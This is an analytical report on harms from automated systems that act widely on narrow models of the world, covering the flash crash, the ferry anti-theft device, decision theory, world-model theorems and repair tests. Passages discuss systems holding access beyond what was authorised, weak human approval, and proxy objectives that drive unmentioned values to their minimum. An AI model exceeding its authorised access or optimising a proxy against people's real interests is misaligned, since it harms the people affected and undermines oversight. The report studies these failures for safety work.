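# Failures of automated systems with broad authority to act and narrow models of the world

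## Authority to act and knowledge of the world

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the share prices of large US companies. The program's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and it sold "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

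A program like this has broad authority to act and a narrow model of the world. It can move billions of dollars without anyone approving the individual trades, and it measures only the market's volume. Comparable systems rank what millions of people read, delete accounts and move the tail of an airliner. Most of the time they work. When one does harm, its code often contains no error, though people tend to look for one. Nancy Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. Usually the developers assumed something false about what the software controls, or didn't provide for a condition it would meet.

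### Authority to act

A system's authority to act is the range, size and speed of the effects it can produce without anyone's approval. Range is how many different things it can do. An administrator's account on a company network has a wide range because it can create users, change passwords and delete files. Size is how much an action changes and for how many people, and an effect counts as larger if nobody can undo it. Speed is how much happens before a person could notice and intervene. The selling program had almost no range because it could only sell, but its authority was still broad because its effects were large and fast.

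Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the term efficacy for a similar idea, a system's ability to perceive and change its environment. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The same underlying model could power both. They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining a system's power over its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reachable only through human intermediaries. Minor power over physical objects and intermediate power exercised through people both rate E.3. A trading program fits this scale badly because a futures market is not a simulation, the program trades without a human intermediary, and no physical object moves.

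Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance, and suggest in a footnote that adding speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. An assessment of a trading program can hardly leave out speed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) that trading systems repeat tasks at speeds "orders of magnitude greater than any human equivalent", so safeguards that had relied on human judgment and speed needed to be reconsidered.

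*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses three numbers from 0 to 1 to measure how far a system operates without human control. D is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves the system's choice and 1 if the system decides alone. O rises as the system becomes harder to override, and F rises as failures take longer to detect. The overall degree of automation is the largest of the three, A = max(D, O, F), on the reasoning that a single weak point is enough to let harm continue unchecked. If a clerk approves every action and can easily stop the system, but mistakes take weeks to surface, D is 0.5 and F might be 0.9, so A is 0.9. Without the clerk, D and A would both be 1, so the clerk's approval lowers the score by only 0.1. The formula leaves out the stakes. A filter that sorts one person's junk mail and a program that sells billions of dollars of futures both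 score 1 because both decide alone, so the definition must account for the size of the stakes separately.

Authority here means what a system can do, whether or not its documentation permits it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, and a written restriction works only if procedures or technical controls enforce it. The same paper says a reviewer needs adequate information, time and a practical ability to refuse for approval to be meaningful. Somebody who clicks "yes" several hundred times a day probably has none of these.

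### The control loop and the world model

Control engineers usually describe a system's knowledge and authority as parts of a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to the thing it controls. Sensors send back feedback, which updates the controller's process model, its representation of the controlled thing's current state. The controller uses this model to choose its next action. In software, the process model may be only a few stored variables.

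In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the unit that controls an airliner's wheel brakes. To brake automatically on landing, the unit needs a process model that includes whether the aircraft has landed, and feedback about this comes partly from switches that detect weight on the wheels. To pulse the brakes in a skid, it needs a model that includes whether the aircraft is skidding, and feedback about wheel speeds. If the wheels touch down too lightly to trigger the switches, the process model still records the aircraft as airborne, and the controller correctly follows its rule by leaving the brakes off. Feedback can be wrong, missing or late, and a process model can also be wrong from the start because its designers misunderstood what it describes.

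In Leveson's control loop, authority consists of the control actions that an organisation assigns to the controller. Leveson and Thomas observe that just drawing the loop can reveal a controller that has the power to act but lacks the feedback it needs to act safely. A diagram of the selling program would show an outgoing arrow for sales and an incoming arrow for volume, but no arrow for price.

A process model covers the present, while a world model represents the state of a system's surroundings and also predicts the effects of the system's actions. A world model can be explicit or contained in a learned policy, where a policy is the rule that determines what a system does from what it has observed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reserves the term for learned representations. A broader definition that also includes variables written by a programmer suits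 automated systems in general better, because many of them never learned anything. Some mathematical results address how much of a world model a policy must contain to succeed.

No model contains everything. Zhu gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which needs to capture only the properties that matter to a weather forecast. A narrow model is therefore not a defect in itself, and a model is narrow only relative to what the system has the power to do. World models differ in which variables they contain, how far ahead they predict, and whether they include the system's own effects, which are easy to overlook. A weather forecast can leave out its own effects because forecasting rain does not cause rain, but a navigation app that sends ten thousand drivers down the same side street has to account for its effect on traffic. Zhu draws the corresponding line between passive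 models, which learn how observations tend to follow one another, and models that predict how the environment responds to an action.

The selling program had a narrow model of the market. Its only market variable was trading volume over the previous minute. It made no forecasts and did not account for how its own sales would affect the price. Volume was also a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said afterwards, in remarks reported by Euromoney, that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of this in volatile markets.

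### Context

Context means the facts about a situation that change which action is right. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the coast of Washington State, where car ferries connect the islands. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled all the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to drag them ashore.

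No component of any car had failed. The anti-theft device tracked only whether the car was moving and whether its engine was running, so it could not distinguish a car on a ferry from a car on a thief's trailer. Missing context, or ignorance of context, is the condition of a system that cannot represent, or was never given, a fact that makes its action wrong. This device could not represent the fact that the car was on a boat. A more elaborate device might have a setting for ferry crossings, but it would still disable the car if nobody switched that setting on.

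Context can also change how much authority is safe to give. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as depending on both the machine and where it works. Being able to run a warehouse on its own does not qualify a robot to work as independently in a care home, because the people around it are different even though its abilities are the same.

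### Four combinations

Authority and knowledge vary independently, so there are four ways to combine them.

| | Narrow knowledge | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow authority** | A thermostat, which reads one temperature and switches one boiler | A translation app, which draws on a great deal about language and the world and can only return text |
| **Broad authority** | An electricity company's program that cuts off every home whose bill is sixty days late | A ship's captain, who commands the vessel and knows the ship, the crew and the weather |

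This report concerns failures in the electricity company's cell. The company's program has data on dates and amounts, but not on the patient on a ventilator in one of the homes, and it can disconnect that home as easily as any other. The thermostat has at least as little information, but the worst it can usually do is leave a room too warm. The translation app also makes mistakes, but a reader has a chance to notice them before anything happens, although one who trusts the app completely is unlikely to catch them.

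Authority and knowledge also vary independently in software that keeps online services running. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by the strongest action each one takes without a new human decision, regardless of the size or fluency of its model. A sophisticated diagnostic system may have permission only to read data, while a simple controller with no general diagnostic ability may carry out one recovery action by itself. Of the 22 audited systems built on language models, fourteen only advised people, six could also investigate on their own without changing anything, and two could make changes, both within tight limits. In the published research on such software, at least, the knowledgeable systems have mostly had little authority.

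A language-model agent with free access to a company's computers might belong in the same category as the ship's captain. However, the captain's knowledge is mostly about the particular ship, while a model trained on much of the public internet may have almost no information about the particular company it works in.

### General and situational knowledge

General knowledge is about how things usually are, such as what a funeral is, how people tend to feel after one, and why a cheerful message would be unwelcome that week. Situational knowledge is about the current case, such as the fact that a particular user's child died in March. A system can have a great deal of one kind and none of the other.

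Zhu's mathematical set-up distinguishes general from situational knowledge fairly precisely. An agent works in an environment, which is in some state at any moment. The next state follows a probability distribution p(next state | state, action, environment), and the agent's observation follows another, p(observation | state, environment). Environments share a common structure, as kitchens do, but differ in their details. General knowledge is knowledge of the shared structure, while situational knowledge is knowledge of which environment the agent is in and that environment's current state. The agent usually has to infer situational knowledge from its history of observations and actions.

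Suppose the program sees the same logins and the same old photographs whether the child is alive or has died. Its policy chooses actions based on the task and the history of observations, so it behaves the same way in both cases, however much it knows about grief. As Zhao and colleagues write, "Reasoning cannot recover information that was never observed". The system has to request another measurement or report that it cannot tell. In practice, the observations rarely match exactly. A grieving parent may stop posting, for example, and a model with better general knowledge can sometimes guess the reason, though a guess is much less reliable than being told.

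A system can also have a fact without understanding why it matters. This gap is as common as the opposite one, and older. A company's database may record a customer's death in a field that the mailing program never reads, or reads but has no rule for acting on. More training can close this gap because general knowledge is the same for everyone, but somebody still has to supply a record, a sensor or a question for the system to learn what happened to a particular family. General knowledge of a particular workplace can also become outdated. Zhao and colleagues warn that a stored repair procedure that was safe last year may be unsafe after the system it repairs has changed.

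### Why people build systems that know so little

Organisations give broad authority to automated systems with narrow models of the world mostly because such systems are cheap, fast and easy to test, and because they are usually right. Cost still matters even now that language models can interpret a much wider range of situations. Zhao and colleagues found that using language models directly to spot anomalies in logs and measurements brought mixed gains at high cost. Small specialised models remain preferable for constant scoring, and large models are better used to write rules for the small ones or to choose where to apply them. Automation has also spread in futures trading. CFTC staff who examined 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 found that the share of orders placed automatically had risen in all the commodity futures markets.

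Narrow systems have an even greater advantage in testing. The anti-theft device had two yes-or-no inputs, so an engineer could quickly test all four cases. With thirty such inputs, there are more than a billion cases. Leveson considers after-the-fact assurance infeasible for technical systems with millions of lines of software. But an exhaustive test of a narrow system covers only the distinctions that the system can make. The device would have passed the "moving, engine off" case, where the correct response was to disable the car. A car on a moving ferry produces the same inputs, so more tests of those two inputs would not have revealed the problem.

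A car that moves with its engine off is probably being taken somewhere its owner would not want, so a rule that assumes this is usually right. How reassuring that is depends on how much authority the rule has. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer once in 10,000 cases. A clerk who applies it to 50 cases a day makes one mistake in 200 working days, and may well catch it. A program that applies it to ten million cases a day makes a thousand mistakes daily. The program's mistakes can also happen all at once, because every copy is missing the same fact. The rental cars in Washington failed together, on the same boats, as soon as the boats moved.

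## Why a system can act widely while modeling little

Every decision-maker leaves out most of the world. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954, used the term "small world" for the simplified problem that remains. A small world lists only some possible states, the available acts, and the outcome of each act in each state. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers whether it will rain and ignores the price of copper. The small world of the anti-theft device in the rental cars had four states, and none of them included a boat.

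### Savage's restriction

Savage proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if she had given every state a probability and every outcome a utility (a number for how good it is), then picked the act with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world, though many economists treat it as the rational way to make any decision.

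Binmore explains that the axioms require only consistency, and consistent beliefs can be wrong. A roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy every axiom while betting on false probabilities. Accuracy has to come from work the decision-maker does before applying the formal theory. As Binmore reads him, Savage imagined her going through every possible course of events and asking what she would believe after each one. Her answers would probably conflict, and she would adjust them until they were consistent. Only then would she have a prior, a single set of starting probabilities. Updating that prior with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, would reproduce all the answers she had already worked out.

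On this account, a world is small if the decision-maker can always consider every possible event before she acts. In a large world, she eventually meets an event she had not considered. Binmore's main example is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. When this happens, a sensible person stops and thinks again, and may change her mind about matters she had thought settled.

A fixed program cannot take that last step. Its designers consider the possible events in advance, and when one they didn't list occurs, the program treats it as whichever listed state produces the same inputs. A short list of states therefore doesn't make a world small in Binmore's sense. The anti-theft device had only four states, but customers drove the cars in a world where unlisted events could occur.

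Fixed rules and learned policies drop distinctions, as probabilistic models do, so it would be a mistake to blame probability theory in particular for narrow models. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) replies to psychologists who think that people decide with the help of stories rather than probabilities. He objects that they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the full-sized world, yet praise their own theory for handling small worlds.

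### What a coarse description costs

*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) points out that even a gift of a million dollars is a gamble, because the recipient might fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or do far better than she expected. Nobody can list all these possibilities, but expected utility theory doesn't require a full list, because it has a property philosophers call partition invariance. Many detailed outcomes can be merged into one coarse outcome without changing the act's expected utility, as long as the coarse outcome's utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs.

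Suppose an act has three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Its expected utility is 1. Merging the two lower outcomes gives a single outcome with probability 2/3 and average utility 1/2, and the expected utility is still (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2) = 1. Any grouping gives the same total because each original utility is still weighted by its own probability.

A coarse description doesn't make a fixed act look better or worse than it is, as long as the averages are correct. But a system that merges two states must behave the same way in both, so it can't act in one and hold back in the other.

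Partition invariance also depends on caring only about the average. Thoma and Weisberg use the same three-outcome gamble to examine Lara Buchak's rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. In their version, the probability of doing at least as well as each level is squared, so the detailed gamble is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the two lower outcomes, which together are worth 1/4 by the same rule, reduces the gamble's value to 4/9. An owner who worries about the worst case as well as the average therefore cannot safely assess a system from a coarse description of what it does.

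The harder requirement is that the averages be correct, since nobody can average over a possibility that never occurred to them. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, compare a decision-maker who is aware of every relevant possibility with one who is aware of only some. They ask when the best choice in the small world would still be part of the best plan in the large one, and prove that two conditions together are enough:

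- **Separable utility.** If u is the utility from the facts and choices she considers and v is the utility from the rest, total utility has the form u + v + kuv, where k is a constant and both 1 + ku and 1 + kv are always positive. Hidden facts can then raise or lower the stakes, but they never reverse the ranking of the acts she is considering.
- **Independent beliefs.** The facts she considers carry no information about the facts she doesn't. If k is 0, she can do without this condition.

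Grant and Quiggin call these conditions "quite stringent", and the anti-theft device breaks both. Disabling the car is a bad act instead of a good one if the car is on a ferry, and a car moving with its engine off is much more likely than other cars to be on one. Where the conditions hold, more awareness would add computation without changing any decision, so the narrow model is the better design. But it is hard to find out whether they hold. In Grant and Quiggin's framework, a person with limited awareness can never know for certain that she is missing something, although past surprises can give her good reason to suspect it.

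### How ignorance limits scale

In a hypothetical example, a system can either act or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting gains 1 in the normal state, which occurs 99% of the time, and loses 50 in a rare state, which occurs the other 1%. The system cannot detect which state it is in.

Acting is worth (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 50) = 0.49 on average, so the system should act. If it could detect the state, it would hold back in the rare state and earn 0.99 on average. Detection is therefore worth 0.50 per decision, and an owner is right not to buy a sensor that costs more than that. The system will still lose 50 about once in every hundred decisions, even though its code and its owner's calculation are correct.

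The average value of acting is easy to misjudge because the rare state seldom appears in the evidence. In a trial of 100 decisions, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it never occurs. Acting would then appear to be worth 1, about twice its true value. If the rare loss were 150 instead of 50, acting would lose 0.51 on average, and 37% of trials would still show only gains.

If the owner multiplies the size of the action by k, the gain in the normal state becomes k. If the harm in the rare state grows with the square of k, it becomes 50k², and the average value of acting without detection is 0.99k − 0.5k².

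| Scale k | Value without detection | Value with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.98 |
| 10 | −40.1 | 9.9 |

Without detection, the value peaks at k = 0.99 and turns negative above 1.98, while with detection it keeps rising. Failing to detect the rare cases lowers the value by 0.50 at the original scale and makes it negative at twice that scale, which is one argument for capping what a poorly informed system may do. Better knowledge raises the limit. A sensor that catches half of the rare cases and gives no false alarms changes the formula to 0.99k − 0.25k², which doubles both the best scale and the value at that scale.

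All of this depends on harm growing faster than gain. If both grew in proportion to k, acting without detection would be worth 0.49k, and ignorance would not limit k. Proportional growth is a fair assumption for a system that makes many small, unconnected decisions, because other people can absorb its scattered errors one at a time, but not for a system whose errors interact. One disabled car on a ferry is a nuisance, but a deck full of them stops the ferries. Similarly, large sales lower the price the seller gets for every remaining unit. The square is only a convenient choice, since with any power above 1 the value of acting rises to a peak and then declines.

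### How much of a model success requires

The invented system does well at a small scale without any representation of the rare state. Yet in 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a "good regulator theorem", which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the "model" in this theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. They prove a more substantial result about agents that can achieve many different goals.

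The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state with probability p. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

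The proof extracts p from the agent's behaviour alone by offering it a choice of bets. The agent must try the action, say, 100 times. If its first move is to the left, it succeeds when the particular next state follows at most k times, and if its first move is to the right, it succeeds when that state follows more than k times. An observer repeats the offer with k rising from 0 and notes where the agent switches from right to left. A switch near 30 implies that p is about 0.3.

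Theorem 1 limits the error of an estimate p̂ obtained in this way, for any depth n greater than 1:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities from an agent's behaviour, with an error that shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often. An agent this capable must therefore have learned those probabilities in some form. Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from behaviour, but these are the person's own beliefs, which may be false.

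A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. At the greatest depth tested, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked on average.

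The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 100, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, and about 1.5 points for one with a probability of 1%. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows for a highly competent agent whose policy treats the 1% event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.1 points for that event would take goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues accept that a highly competent agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions, and the rare state in the invented example could easily be one of them.

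Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, where the goal must come true right after the first action. Nobody can recover a world model from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal for every goal of this kind. The agent needs only the best action for each goal, and knowing that action isn't enough to infer how likely it is to work. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and nobody can infer them from the agent's choices. An agent with short-term goals may still have a world model, but it can succeed without one. For example, a program whose task each minute is to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume can do this perfectly with no model of how its sales affect the market.

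### When the agent cannot observe everything

Missing context is a failure of observation, but Theorem 1 assumes that the agent observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also allows the agent to choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true states. The agent can wander at random until it has passed through the right state often enough, perhaps without ever being able to tell that it has succeeded. Its only real decision is the opening bet, and it needs p to make it.

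Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals with no information about p. This limits what the extension implies for automated systems in use, because their owners can reward only what someone has recorded, such as clicks, sales or complaints.

Average scores further weaken the pressure to distinguish states. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory merges them must bet badly on at least one. Let q be the share of the evaluation made up of such cases, and let γ be the margin by which the right bet's chance of winning exceeds 50%. The agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate is then at least (q/2) × 4γ/(1 + 2γ). If the right bets win 90%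 of the time and such cases make up 1% of the evaluation, the minimum shortfall is about 0.44%. An agent that got everything else right would lose no more than that, and few owners would notice. If the evaluation contains no such cases, merging the histories does not lower the agent's score.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, requiring an agent to do nearly as well as possible in every environment, not merely on average. They prove that if two environments lead through the same observed state and no action is good in both, the agent's memory must differ between them. If the same action is good in both, the agent can safely ignore the difference. The anti-theft device fails this standard, though it would pass a test of average performance in a city without ferries.

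A narrow model can even help a system with a limited job. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that competence at a limited set of intended results implies only a partial world model, covering the states and actions that lead to those results. In its experiments with a robot arm moving blocks on a table, planners with partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than planners with full ones. The benefit depended on correct information about which actions would work in which states. When that information was wrong and the planner had little time to search, it failed badly even with a perfect simulator of the table.

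### From theorems to deployed systems

These theorems show that if an agent reliably achieves enough long-range goals, its policy must encode a good deal about its environment. Having authority does not imply such knowledge, because an organisation can give a program an administrator's password on its first day without testing it on any goals. Good performance at the assigned task does not imply it either, since the task may involve only immediate outcomes, or its evaluation may leave out rare states.

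Even when an agent has a world model, it may not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), agents built on language models often have partial world models scattered across their prompts, model weights, stored documents, tools and controlling code, which makes the world models hard to inspect and update.

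The environments in the theorems are also easier to act in than real ones. Their probabilities never change, so an agent only has to learn them once. Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one, because the agent must also learn which variables cause which. They also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state by some sequence of actions, so no mistake is permanent. Many real mistakes are permanent, such as when a program deletes the only copy of a file or flies an aircraft into the ground.

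## Telling missing context from bugs and wrong objectives

When a program deletes the only copy of a file, the loss looks the same whether the program had faulty code, had the wrong goal or lacked information about the file. Each cause needs a different fix, and an owner who chooses the wrong one will probably lose another file. A repair test helps tell the causes apart. The owner imagines correcting only the code, only the goal or only the missing information, and asks whether the program would still have deleted the file.

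### The repair tests

An automatic lawn sprinkler might have a moisture probe in the soil, a gauge in the well that supplies it, and a calendar where the household enters garden parties. Its program scores each possible watering. It adds points for greener grass, subtracts some for the water used, and subtracts many for soaking anyone. Its specification is to do whatever scores best on the information it has.

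Suppose the probe reports moisture as a fraction, so that 0.35 means 35%, but the code mistakenly reads the number as a percentage. The system treats damp soil as almost perfectly dry, and the sprinkler runs all night and floods the cellar. This is a bug, because the running system doesn't do what its specification requires. Correcting the units in the code would have kept the sprinkler off without any change to the score or the probe.

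A wrong objective is a goal, reward or score that ranks outcomes differently from how its owners or the people it affects would. Suppose the sprinkler's code is correct, but the owner has deleted the penalty for water use, so the score rewards greenness however much water it takes. In a drought, the sprinkler empties the well, even though the gauge shows the level falling throughout. Restoring the penalty would save the well, but a more accurate gauge wouldn't, because the score doesn't depend on the water level.

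The sprinkler can soak eighty wedding guests even with correct code and the original score if nobody entered the wedding in the calendar. A larger penalty for soaking people would not help, because the program treats an empty calendar as an empty lawn. The cause is missing context, since a calendar entry would have kept the guests dry without any change to the code or the score.

Each repair has to change only its own element, because otherwise any repair could fix any failure. A programmer could have saved the wedding by adding a line of code that keeps the sprinkler off on June 14, but that line contains a fact about the wedding, so it counts as added knowledge. A ten-minute cut-off would have reduced the harm in all three cases. It is a sensible precaution, but it can't be used to identify the cause because it helps whatever the cause is.

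Many machines follow a rule and have no score to optimize. The anti-theft device that disabled rental cars on ferries would have ignored any extra input about ferries, because its rule didn't use such input. For such a machine, the objective is the purpose its designers had in mind, and applying the test means asking what rule they would have written for that purpose if the device had had the missing fact.

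Developers sometimes run a repair test on a real system. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because seagulls were standing in the street and would not move. The objective was fine, since the cars' users did want them to avoid obstacles. The cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Developers later added that knowledge, which solved the problem.

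Some of their other examples are harder to classify. A self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through a puddle and drenches a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model, which doesn't represent splashing people as undesirable. By the repair test it looks more like a wrong objective, because a car that counted only travel time would still drive through even if it forecast the splash perfectly. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida, by contrast, ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. If it had been able to recognise the mess, its task of removing dirt from the floor would have been reason enough to steer around it.

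A robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that the scratch is undesirable. If its goal is a fixed score that ignores scratches, the objective is wrong. If its goal is to do what its owner wants, the owner's dislike of scratches is a fact about the world that the robot lacks, so it is missing context. Whether the same gap counts as a wrong objective or missing context therefore depends on how the designers wrote the goal.

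### How engineers divide the causes

Car makers have to formally separate faults from other causes of hazards, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a different standard for each. The ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and assumes that the vehicle is safe when they work as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), doesn't make this assumption and covers hazards that arise without such malfunctions.

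The newer standard (ISO, 2022) divides the causes of these hazards into insufficient specification and insufficient performance. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it omits an uncommon road sign, so the car can't respond to the sign properly. Performance is insufficient if a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, hinders the system. Either weakness can have no effect until a "triggering condition" activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

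This division separates bugs from everything else, but not wrong objectives from missing context. ISO's examples of insufficient specification include both the unlisted road sign and an incomplete rule about how much distance to keep from the car in front. The sign is missing from what the car can represent, while the distance rule may be closer to a wrong objective.

Even what counts as a bug is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret all these insufficiencies as systematic faults, just as one could call the sprinkler's lack of information about the wedding a design defect. It treats them separately because they need different countermeasures. Checking the code against its specification would not reveal that the specification omits a road sign, so engineers look for insufficiencies by testing many scenarios, deliberately introducing possible triggering conditions,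 and monitoring incidents once the cars are on the road.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), classifies the causes of accidents by where they occur in the control loop. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) lists four requirements for control: a goal, the ability to act, the ability to observe, and a model of the thing being controlled, called the process model. Either a flawed algorithm or an inaccurate process model is enough to make a controller choose the wrong action. Leveson considers mismatches between the process model and reality the most frequent source of accidents, particularly those in which components interact badly though none has failed. Most often the model is incomplete, with no appropriate behaviour defined for some state or disturbance. Leveson's aim is a model complete enough that using it violates no safety constraint.

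It can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the algorithm or the model. Engineers first analysed the safety of implanted pacemakers assuming that the patients would be adults, who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children. Leveson discusses this under control algorithms, which can become unsafe when the environment changes. By the repair test, it could equally be missing context, because the program was right for adults and had no information that the patient was a child.

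Leveson blames most software-related losses on false assumptions and unforeseen conditions. These are errors in the requirements, the statement of what the software should do. If she is right, correcting the code to match its specification would prevent few of these losses. A false assumption about what the software should achieve is close to a wrong objective, while an unforeseen condition is usually missing context.

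*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, traces errors through six stages: data and observations, state and memory, prediction, evaluation and planning, action, and feedback. It assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety becomes corrupted. Later stages that only pass the error along don't count as further causes. For example, if a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, its model may predict a clear path and its planner may choose that path, leaving the robot unable to stop in time. The rule assigns the resulting collision to state and memory rather than to planning.

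The rule also separates two failures that can look identical from outside. If the planner's objective leaves out a hazard, the first error is in evaluation. If the objective includes the hazard but the world model underestimates it, the error may have begun in prediction. Wang and colleagues want to avoid blaming an inaccurate world model for a missing safety objective, or a complete objective for inaccurate predictions.

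The sprinkler is not a road vehicle, but the three schemes would classify its failures roughly as follows.

| Failure | ISO | Leveson | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread units | Fault | False process model, because the code updates it wrongly | State and memory |
| Greenness whatever the water use | Insufficient specification | Flawed control algorithm, or a wrong instruction from the owner | Evaluation and planning |
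| Unlisted wedding | Insufficient specification, or insufficient performance if a sensor missed the guests | Incomplete process model | Data and observations |

Under STAMP, the misread units and the unlisted wedding both leave the controller with a process model that doesn't match the lawn. To separate the bug from the missing context, an investigator has to ask why the model was wrong. The stages show where an error entered the system, but a programmer can make a coding error at any of them, so the investigator still needs the repair test to determine what kind of error it was.

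### A variable missing from the objective

A missing variable does different damage depending on whether it is missing from the objective or from the world model. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses variables missing from the objective. The paper describes the world by L attributes that a person values. Her utility U rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with each attribute. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising the proxy towards its highest possible value.

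One example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the machine shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Anyone who evaluated the feed at that point would have seen only improvement. But the proxy can still go higher, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other attributes are at zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower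 than at the start.

Under Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the result can get. For any utility level u, however low, and any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute, complete optimisation leads to a utility of u or less, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

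The proof in the harmful direction starts from a state with the highest proxy value that the machine can reach while keeping utility at u or above. Such a state exists because the set is compact. From there, the machine can raise the proxy value further by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one, so complete optimisation must leave the set.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and raising any attribute must always use resources at some minimum rate. As an attribute grows, the value added by each further unit of resources used to raise it must never increase and must shrink towards zero.

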